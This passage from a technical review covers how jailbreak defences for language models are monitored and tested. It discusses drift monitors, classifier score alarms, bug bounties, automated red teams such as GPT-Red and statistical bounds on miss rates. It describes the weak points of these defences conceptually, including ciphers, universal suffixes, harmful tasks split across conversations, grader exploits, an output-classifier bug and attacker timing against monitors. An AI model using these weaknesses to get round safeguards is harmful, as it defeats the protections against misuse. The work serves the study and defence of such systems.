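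Each average covers ten prompts, and an alarm needs three averages in a row. The earlier two averages reach back two prompts further than the latest one, so each decision depends on the last 12 prompts. Once an attacker has sent 12 prompts in a new style, the old style no longer affects the monitor's decision.

Such a short memory also discards weak evidence that could have added up over time. Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a monitor that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. They used eleven attack methods and four open chat models, leaving out one method at a time as the unseen source. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unseen source halfway through. Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of the streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams from a single known source. Limiting SR-DKW's memory to ten prompts cut its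 detection rate to 37.7%, so its advantage comes from its long memory.

Long memory can also cause false alarms. In a separate test with both thresholds fixed, lengthening the streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts raised the share of known-source streams with a false alarm from 0% to 14.8% for SR-DKW and from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3. An operator using a cumulative monitor therefore has to set the threshold for the length of stream the monitor will run on.

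### New attacks that resemble old ones

Persist-3 missed more than half of the new sources, mainly those that resembled a known one. Qian and colleagues measured this with a margin Δ, the average evidence against the nearest known source minus the threshold. Across the eleven attack methods, the correlation between this margin and the detection rate was 0.98. They also proved a lower bound on the chance of an alarm once 12 prompts from the new source have arrived:

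chance of alarm ≥ 1 − 3K × exp(−20Δ² ÷ b²)

K is the number of known sources, and b is the largest possible evidence, which is 5.3 with 199 calibration prompts. The nearest source determines the bound because the evidence against every source has to exceed the threshold.

The bound is loose at this window length. With eight known sources, it is above zero only if Δ exceeds about 40% of b. In the example with 199 calibration prompts, the average evidence against every source must be at least 4.7 out of a possible 5.3. The theory therefore guarantees detection only for attacks that lie almost entirely outside the known ones, and the evidence that less extreme attacks can be detected comes from experiments. If a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no monitor that relies on these p-values can detect it.

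### Adding the monitor to an existing guard

Qian and colleagues then replayed recorded streams through two existing defences, MTK and the prompt classifier Prompt Guard 2, with and without a monitor. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to a stricter review. The table shows the share of originally successful jailbreaks that each combination stopped or sent to review, and the extra prompts that needed review:

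| System | Successful jailbreaks stopped or escalated | Extra prompts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | none |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% |
| MTK with SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | none |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 with SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% |

The monitors added 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points. Of the extra prompts they escalated, 5.3% to 7.7% were successful jailbreaks, compared with 5.9% of all prompts in these streams, so the extra prompts were hardly more dangerous than average. Much of the gain may come from reviewing more prompts. The researchers acknowledge that adding any trigger can only increase the number of attacks caught, and that they didn't compare their monitors with other triggers set to the same alarm rate.

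The replay also assumes that a review always prevents the harmful answer and that attackers don't react to it. It includes no ordinary users, so it can't show how often the monitor would inconvenience them.

### The need for a steady stream from one attacker

Persist-3 is designed for a stream that contains only attacks and stays with one source for at least 12 prompts. A real service receives mostly harmless prompts from many people at once. An operator could run a separate monitor for each account, but few accounts may send enough attacks for this to work. Running the monitor only on prompts the guard has flagged would leave out the attacks the guard misses.

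The monitor is less reliable when the source of prompts changes quickly. When Qian and colleagues alternated between known and new sources every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm during 45% of the new-source stretches. With a switch every three prompts, this fell to 8%, although 61% of the streams still had at least one alarm during a new-source stretch. Rapid switching between known sources caused false alarms, which occurred in 61% of streams with a switch every five prompts and 2.7% with a switch every 40. The tests didn't include an attacker who can observe the monitor and time the switches to defeat it.

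### Watching the classifier's scores

Leong studied a monitor that needs no attack samples. It compares the classifier's latest 100 scores with 100 reference scores from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = largest gap, over all thresholds τ, between the share of recent scores at or below τ and the share of reference scores at or below τ

For example, if 95% of reference scores and 70% of recent scores are at or below 0.3, D is at least 0.25, the difference between the two proportions. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set using streams that don't change.

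In the main test, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five changed sets, such as paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks or optimised suffixes. Leong ran 800 combinations of classifier, change, random seed and window length. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of them, meaning it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. It eventually raised an alarm on every stream with a change, so the failures were all false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. The average delay with a 100-score window was 39.7 prompts.

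The delay varied widely with the classifier and the kind of change. The table gives average delays in prompts for three of the changes, over windows of 100 and 200 scores:

| Classifier | Paraphrased requests | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 28 | 28 |

Optimised suffixes are therefore a poor stand-in for unseen jailbreaks even when testing the monitor. An operator who tested ShieldGemma only with suffixes would expect an alarm after 28 prompts, but paraphrased requests took three times as long to trigger one.

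These delays also assume that every prompt after the change belongs to the new set. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, the score-window test detected at least 80% of changes only once the new prompts made up 20% of traffic. Two methods that accumulate evidence could detect a 4% share, but took more than 900 prompts to do so. A hundred attacks among a million harmless prompts is a share of about 0.01%, far below either figure, so a score monitor that covers all traffic would be very unlikely to notice a new jailbreak at that rate.

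Changes in ordinary traffic can also set off the monitor. Leong calibrated it on a single collection of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that included conversations, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative mixture brought it down to 2.6%. Creative writing contributed most, because even the pieces the classifier scored as safe had a different pattern of scores.

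### A change in scores is not a loss of accuracy

An alarm from this monitor means that the scores have changed, but the classifier may be working as well as before. For example, scores change when more people send harmful requests, even if the classifier catches all of them. Accuracy can also collapse while the scores look normal. Leong showed this with 22 suffix attacks that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa gave most of them scores close to those of harmless prompts, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

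The monitor on Llama Guard 3 detected the same 22 attacks in 14 of 40 runs, each time because the scores had moved towards "unsafe". It therefore raised more alarms for the classifier that recognised most of the attacks than for the one they got past. The runs reuse the same few prompts, so these figures are not reliable detection rates, but they show that a score alarm can miss attacks that get past the classifier.

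A more direct approach is to estimate the error rate itself, which requires some correct labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from another model:

estimated error = error on unlabelled inputs, judged by the model's labels + (true error − error judged by the model's labels, both on human-labelled inputs)

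The term in brackets corrects for mistakes in the model's labels. The monitor raises an alarm when there is high confidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. The monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however bad the model's labels are.

In a test on a question-answering model, each step had one human-labelled input and 15 without human labels. The error exceeded the allowed level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a version that used only the human labels.

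Zhang and colleagues did not test safety classifiers, where rare attacks would make error much harder to estimate. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, 500 randomly chosen prompts will probably contain none, so the estimated error will reflect only how the classifier treats harmless prompts. An operator would have to label more of the suspicious prompts, which requires some other way to find them.

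### Why old calibration data is hard to reuse

After an alarm, an operator might try to correct the threshold without collecting new labels. One method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to old calibration samples that resemble the new inputs. Each sample's weight is a density ratio, which is how much more common such an input is in the new traffic than in the old. The conformal guarantee holds again if the ratios are accurate and only the mix of inputs has changed, not the correct label for any given input.

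Leong estimated the ratios by training a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the safety classifier computes for each text. This failed without warning for three of the four safety classifiers. Each embedding has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred inputs, so the simple classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It classified every old sample as completely unlike the new ones, so all 300 received the same minimum weight, and equal weights leave the calibration almost unchanged.

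The goal was for the system's set of allowed labels to include the true label 90% of the time. On paraphrased requests, the rate for Llama Guard 3 was only 17.5%, and reweighting added 1.5 percentage points. For DeBERTa, the one classifier that avoided the failure, the rate rose from 39.5% to 78.5%.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights partly repaired the method. On public jailbreaks, Llama Guard 3 rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma from 69.0% to 89.5%. The method failed again for ShieldGemma with 64 numbers, and for both classifiers with 128. Leong did not measure the improvement on the other kinds of change.

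Even these gains may not mean better filtering. The system can include the true label by returning both "safe" and "unsafe", which leaves the input undecided, and Leong didn't measure how often this happened. The calibration samples were also all harmless and the new inputs all harmful, so reweighting the samples couldn't show how the classifier scores harmful text.

Reweighting can't help when the old samples contain nothing like the new attacks. If every calibration sample carries a universal suffix and attackers start sending jailbreaks written as stories, no set of weights will make the suffixes represent the stories. The simple classifier should then separate the two groups perfectly.

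### Measuring the distance between proxies and real attacks

The quantities behind these alarms can also measure how far a set of proxies is from real attacks. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Leong used them this way, but the calculations follow from their definitions.

An operator could enter the proxies in Persist-3 as the only known source and then run a sample of real attacks through it. With 199 proxies, average evidence near 1 would mean the monitor can't distinguish the real attacks from the proxies. An average near 5.3 would mean almost every real attack lies further out than all the proxies. Persist-3 uses the language model's activations, so this distance doesn't show whether the real attacks would be harder or easier for a separate classifier to catch.

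Leong's statistic D is more useful if the operator uses it to compare the classifier's scores on the proxies with its scores on real attacks. The miss rate is the share of attacks that score at or below the threshold, so the miss rates on the proxies and the real attacks can't differ by more than D at any threshold. This bound is never looser than Rahman and colleagues' bound based on total variation distance, because it ignores differences between attacks that don't affect the score. With only a few real attacks, the estimate of D is uncertain.

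Both measurements also depend on which real attacks the operator has collected. These are mostly the ones its classifier caught, which will have higher scores than the ones it missed. Proxies can resemble the collected attacks but differ greatly from the missed ones.

### Attacks that look like ordinary traffic

A monitor that looks for unusual inputs will not reliably notice an attack that resembles ordinary use. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm over a conversation, and it flagged only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks. The jailbreaks were fluent requests, some split over several messages that each looked harmless, so no signs of harm accumulated.

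When an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, the evidence is spread across the user's history. A monitor that checks only the latest requests can miss the pattern if the user also sends many ordinary ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defence that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are, and has a language model judge them together. This worked better than judging each prompt alone, even when the history contained many harmless prompts.

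An attacker can also spread a task over many conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that links evidence across conversations to find cyberattacks by AI agents. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it detected 81.1% to 87.2% of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor detected 75.0% and wrongly flagged 2.72%. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the cross-conversation monitor detected 85.0% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor had to wrongly flag 9.01% to detect as many.

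## Red teams and bounties as samples of real attackers

A developer can also get new attacks by paying a red team to invent them or by offering a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Unlike a fixed set of test prompts, these people change their method when a filter blocks them, so they are the closest stand-in a developer has for an adaptive attacker. They still differ from real attackers, so if 200 paid people fail to break a filter, the developer has to judge whether someone with different skills, more time and harmful intent could break it.

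### Anthropic's first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype of Anthropic's input and output classifiers through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and a language model graded their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

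Every participant worked on the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak, for this purpose, was one strategy that drew detailed answers to all ten. The reward for a report rose with the number of questions it answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. The grading worked as follows:

1. A model without safety training answered each question.
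2. A language model turned those answers into a checklist of key information.
3. Another language model scored each submitted answer against the checklist.
4. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's average answer.

Participants knew how the system was built. They also learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once.

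None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the 50% standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even across all their reports.

The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimated range. Sharma and colleagues had logs of queries but no record of the time participants spent thinking between them, so they divided the programme into blocks of equal length and counted a participant as working in any block that contained one of their queries. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The survey paid $50 regardless of the hours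 reported, but Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

### What the participants were really attacking

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for any company to deploy it. A later version with a false-positive rate of about 1.7% let through an even smaller share of the participants' prompts. But the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the comparison may not be representative.

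The most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. Some replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vaguer ones, and others drew out very long answers that happened to include many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues read these answers and judged them much less useful than the unprotected model's. Paying participants by a checklist encourages them to satisfy it, which doesn't help an attacker who wants a working weapon.

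Rewording the questions also changes how the block rates should be read. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against several versions of the system:

| System | Prompts that drew a successful answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | 14% |
| With the input classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

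Even the unprotected model gave a successful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because many had drifted too far from the original question. The classifiers cut successes from 14% to 0.5%, so reporting "99.5% blocked" would credit the classifiers with stopping prompts that would have failed anyway.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded it when judging the classifiers, which is reasonable for a test of the classifiers alone, but a real attacker would gladly have used it.

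### The successor programme of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and kept the 50% standard. They call an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it answers more than five of the eight, and they divide the number of such attacks by the number of queries that red teamers sent. They tested four systems, starting with their own version of the 2025 design, this time with thresholds suited to ordinary use:

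| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

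Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the first row were universal, meaning they drew answers to all eight questions at the 50% standard. Their finders reported an average of 27 hours' work. The design had withstood the first programme, but testers found these universal jailbreaks in the second. The looser thresholds are one likely reason, though the classifiers, the questions and the amount of testing had also changed.

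Red teamers attacked the last system, which Anthropic built for production use, for an estimated 1,736 hours. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find and did not yield answers to all eight questions. The red teamers sent about 114 queries an hour, so they probably used scripts to send many of them.

The ranking of the newer systems is uncertain. One more discovery against the last system would have doubled its rate to about 10 per million, the worst of the three. Anthropic also changed the programme for the last two rows. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, handed out practice questions with their checklists, and replaced four of the eight questions. Each change could affect who takes part and what they choose to report.

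In the bounty, no jailbreak got the two-stage system in the third row to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the same classifiers therefore depended on who tested them.

### How the sample differs from real attackers

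Some features of these programmes make the red team stronger than a typical attacker, and others make it weaker:

| | Red teamers in the bounties | Real attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Mostly experienced jailbreakers | Anyone from a novice copying a prompt to a professional team |
| Time | About 26 hours each in 2025 | Possibly months |
| Motive | Legal income, reputation, curiosity | A harmful result that works |
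| Payment | Cash once an answer passes a set standard | None, unless they can sell the jailbreak |
| Access | Free use, with a description of the system | Paid or limited use, with the risk of a ban |
| Feedback | Notice of which answers passed | Their own judgment, often without expertise |

Red teams get access and feedback that a novice wouldn't, which makes the test more conservative, but their limited time makes it less so. The effect of motive is harder to judge. Anthropic screened its applicants for ethics, which deliberately excluded the people most like the attackers it fears. A reward can also end the search too early. Sharma and colleagues point out that participants were paid for jailbreaks that drew out half the detail of the unprotected model's answers, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

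Larger prizes may narrow this gap. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reported $300,000 in prize money for people who develop ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. But someone who finds a powerful jailbreak can still keep it or sell it to a buyer who pays more.

Developers can also give red teams extra advantages, since a real attacker might put in much more effort. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan to do this. The red team might know every detail of the safeguards, or attack a version with looser thresholds. The plan also favours testers who did not help build the safeguards, since they are less likely to share the builders' blind spots. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability,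 but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

### Two meanings of "universal"

A universal jailbreak in a bounty and a universal perturbation in an optimisation study are different objects. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define a universal jailbreak as a procedure. It takes any question and produces a prompt that draws out the same response as unrestricted access would, and it must run automatically or be trivial for a person to carry out. For a request q and a fixed change s:

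universal perturbation: prompt = q + s, with the same s for every q

universal jailbreak: prompt = g(q), where g is an easy procedure

Adding a fixed string is one of many such procedures. A cipher changes every letter of every request, so two enciphered prompts may share no text even though the procedure is the same. Having a second language model reword each request until the target complies also qualifies, if the software is easy to run. In the terms Mummadi and colleagues defined for images, this rewording is an attack fitted to each input.

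In the four-prompt example, no single change got more than two prompts past the filter, but a novice who tried all three changes on each prompt would have a universal jailbreak in the bounty's sense. A developer who reported the universal risk of 50% as the risk from universal jailbreaks would understate that risk by half.

The bounty standard is stricter in other ways. Ben-Tov and colleagues' strongest suffixes worked on 20% to 60% of instructions, which is a lot for a fixed string. At 60%, such a suffix would get answers to an average of 4.8 of Cunningham and colleagues' eight questions and would usually not count as a high-risk vulnerability. A bounty also depends on how detailed the answers are, while a test of a classifier's miss rate only checks whether the prompt got through.

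Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much universality matters for a weapon that takes many steps. They suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as their best red teamer did. With ten independent steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because success on one step makes success on the others very likely. The steps in the programme also varied in difficulty. Red teamers succeeded on the easiest question in over 30 reports and on the hardest in four.

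### What a mixed collection of jailbreaks contains

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounties, from expert red teams at the British and American government AI institutes, and from published work. Counting the entries in their catalogue gives this mix:

| Source | Ciphers and encodings | Optimised strings | Other techniques | Total |
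|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties | 11 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Red-teaming organisations | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Published work | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 19 | 2 | 7 | 28 |

The published ciphers are standard codes such as Morse and Base64, while those from the bounties are often home-made, and many are combined with other techniques.

Academic test suites differ from this collection, in which ciphers are the most common kind of attack. The four attacks that Yu and colleagues used against ReFAT included no cipher, and neither did the six families in Chen and colleagues' comparison of simulated and collected attacks. A defence could therefore score well on either suite without being tested on ciphers. Universal suffixes, the usual form of universal perturbation in text, resemble only two of the 28 attacks in the collection.

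Zhu and colleagues chose the 28 to cover a broad range of techniques, so the set is not a random sample. The mix also reflects the defence the red teamers faced. People who attack a filter that reads text have a good reason to hide the text, and they might have attacked another kind of filter differently. A developer should therefore not train on 68% ciphers in the hope of matching future attacks.

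Zhu and colleagues also ran the jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts on each of three protected models. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. A few complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the prompts through, but reduced the model's accuracy on harmless biology questions by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, got 92% to 100% of the prompts through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

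This attack adds an optimised string that works across requests, so it is both a universal perturbation and a universal jailbreak. The other optimised strings in the collection came from a ready-made set and also barely reduced the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that only Boundary Point Jailbreaking combined a small loss of accuracy with high evasion, so the ready-made strings can't have got through often. An optimised string is a severe test when fitted to the classifier in use but a weak one when borrowed. Neither kind tests the classifier against the ciphers.

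The loss of accuracy also matters for the bounties. Developers could once hope that a jailbreak that beat the filter would also make the model's answer less accurate. Averaged over the jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on this loss when they argue that a model is safe.

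### Automated red teams

An automated attacker can keep trying attacks long after human testers would stop. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The model trained mainly on prompt injection and less on jailbreaks, so its results are indirect evidence about safety classifiers.

GPT-Red trains against defender models that are learning at the same time. It earns a reward when an attack works, and a defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders pushed it to search for each one's weaknesses. Attacks fitted to one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight. An automated attacker can therefore produce varied samples of attacks, but each sample partly reflects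 the model the attacker trained against.

To test GPT-Red on scenarios outside its training, Wallace and colleagues used a 2025 competition in which people attacked AI agents with prompt injections. They had a model replace each human attack with its own, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack without practice, and better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red succeeded most often, but the researchers add that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers.

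GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red met all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and tested the result in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | Resisted all of them |
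| GPT-Red writing new attacks in the same competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks kept out of training | Resisted between 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

A developer who had tested only with the replayed human attacks would have concluded that the model was immune. Those attacks date from a competition against older models, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6. The second row reports a harder test, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so the figure may make it look more robust than it is. But the test also left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product, so real attackers would have a harder time than GPT-Red did.

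### From red-team hours to real-world risk

Clymer and colleagues work through how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of harm. They call the whole argument a *safety case*, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Their hypothetical attackers are novices who work alone with less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The method has five steps:

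1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered.
2. Each member of the red team tries to get answers. The developer plots the time each member spends evading the safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled, which gives one curve per person.
3. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards that it tests separately. When a red teamer would have lost an account, for example, the developer lets them carry on but adds the time that a second red team needed to get a new account.
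4. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours that the red team worked. The result is E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. The developer uses E(r) to delay the attacker's progress.

If a novice with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, the fifth step is:

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q days

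Suppose a novice makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers, and the curves imply 30 days of evasion for 100 requests. An unprotected model would bring the novice to a certain chance of success on day 20. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance on day 50. The safeguards then prevent harm to the extent that people give up in between:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success over the time that novices are willing to spend

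Subtracting the harm expected if the model did not exist gives the risk that the model adds.

The fourth step is the most fragile because of universal jailbreaks. A person makes slow progress until they find one, and can then fulfil every remaining request with almost no extra effort, so the curve stays nearly flat and then jumps. The first high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours to find. A smooth line fitted to the first 26 hours of such a search would predict slow progress indefinitely.

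Several assumptions connect the red team's curves to real attackers:

| Assumption | Support that Clymer and colleagues suggest | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The requests resemble what attackers would ask | Expert judgment | Success can vary widely from question to question, as it did in Anthropic's programme |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | Nearly identical systems | A bug in the live system, like the one that let 128 extra tokens through |
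| Red teamers are more capable on average than individual novices, with equal resources and real incentives | Hiring on past success, paying for results, barring people with shares in the company | A novice copies a jailbreak that an expert wrote |
| The safeguards haven't adapted to this red team in particular | No training on its prompts beyond the usual patching | Developers reuse the prompts to improve the classifier |
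| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Small differences between the two settings | The model recognises a test |
| Estimates for bans and patches are cautious | A separate red team, plus expert allowance for illegal methods | A market in ready-made accounts |
| Safeguards cost attackers only time, and attackers make the same requests in the same order | Expert judgment | Attackers drop the blocked steps and find that help elsewhere |
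| Attempts are independent, and their number is fixed | Cautious estimates | One published jailbreak helps many people at once and attracts more |

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions in their risk model are false, but argue that a developer can choose numbers that make the errors exaggerate the risk. A developer can do this by adding days for bans or raising the number of attempts. It is much less clear how to be cautious about a novice copying an expert, because the skill of the best attacker who publishes then matters more than that of the average red teamer.

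Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release. The red team continues to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would, and buys those a novice could afford. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In an illustrative simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is enough. They acknowledge that this approach fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

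### Adaptive attackers and the safeguards of late 2026

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) argue in *STACK* that a time-limited exercise could severely overestimate security against sophisticated attackers. They built a set of layered filters against which a standard attack had a 0% success rate on clearly harmful requests. An attack designed for those layers succeeded on 71% of such requests.

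Defenders reply that the bounties already allow for adaptation, since participants know the design and revise their attacks. Defenders also use successful attacks to repair their systems. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, designed their exchange classifier around the attacks that had beaten the 2025 system. This is a good answer to the charge of static testing, but testing time is still limited, and repairs depend on someone reporting a break before someone else uses it.

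Not everyone who finds a jailbreak takes part in a programme, and the developer may not accept what they find. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Such disputes are likely with Fable 5 because, according to its system card (the document that reports its safety tests), classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user can therefore get an answer about hacking without getting the capability that the safeguards restrict.

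A common scale could settle some of these arguments. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft framework, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, for grading jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on the capability gained, scope, ease of use and ease of discovery. The scope score treats universality as a matter of degree, from zero for a jailbreak that works for a single action or target to three for one that works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign. The capability gained counts most, so a very broad jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating. To rate a universal perturbation that gets past a filter on every request, testers would still need to check what the model then provides.

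Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Claude Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than that no universal jailbreak exists, and how reassuring it is depends on how many people searched, for how long and with what tools.

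## What a finite number of attacks can prove

If every attack in a test fails, the result is more reassuring the more attacks the testers tried and the more closely those attacks resemble real ones. Statistical methods can bound the uncertainty from a small sample and from differences between test attacks and real ones, but testing more attacks of the same kind reduces only the uncertainty from a small sample.

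### No misses in 300 attacks

Suppose a classifier catches all 300 attacks in a test. If the attacks are independent draws from one population and the classifier's true miss rate is 1%, the chance of this result is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A higher miss rate would make it even less likely. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For any reasonably large number of attacks n,

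95% upper bound after no misses ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact version to tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used public set, its failure rate is at most 0.57% with 95% confidence. This bound still allows about 5,700 failures in a million such prompts.

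Turning a rate into a number of failures also requires defining failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one model gave gibberish in 6.1% of its responses, while another gave almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.1%.

Like a conformal guarantee, the bound applies only to the population that the attacks came from.

### Attacks built from the same parts

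Attacks that share a template or a perturbation are not independent, so 300 of them carry less information than 300 unrelated ones. Kaur corrects for this with a standard formula for groups of k related attacks:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if the classifier always either catches the whole group or misses all of it.

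If the 300 attacks consist of 12 universal perturbations, each added to 25 requests, then with ρ = 0.1 the effective sample size is about 88, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to 3.3%. With ρ = 1, the effective size is 12 and the bound is 22%. If all 300 attacks carry the same perturbation and ρ is 1, the test counts as a single trial and the bound is 95%. Kaur warns that putting the effective size into the usual bound is a rough approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation.

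A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the developer has to estimate it from other tests or assume a high value. A high value is often realistic for universal perturbations. The reference-prompt detector in *Beyond AUROC* tended to catch either nearly all or nearly none of a set of similar suffix attacks.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which used 328 test prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts drew a response that was judged more harmful than a refusal, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can cause a failure. Users receive responses, but readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 were.

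### How much a clean result should change a developer's mind

A developer may want to know whether a model fails at rate p or at half that rate. After a test with no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative. With 520 prompts and p = 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so a developer who gave the higher rate a 50% chance before the test should now give it 7%. With p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%.

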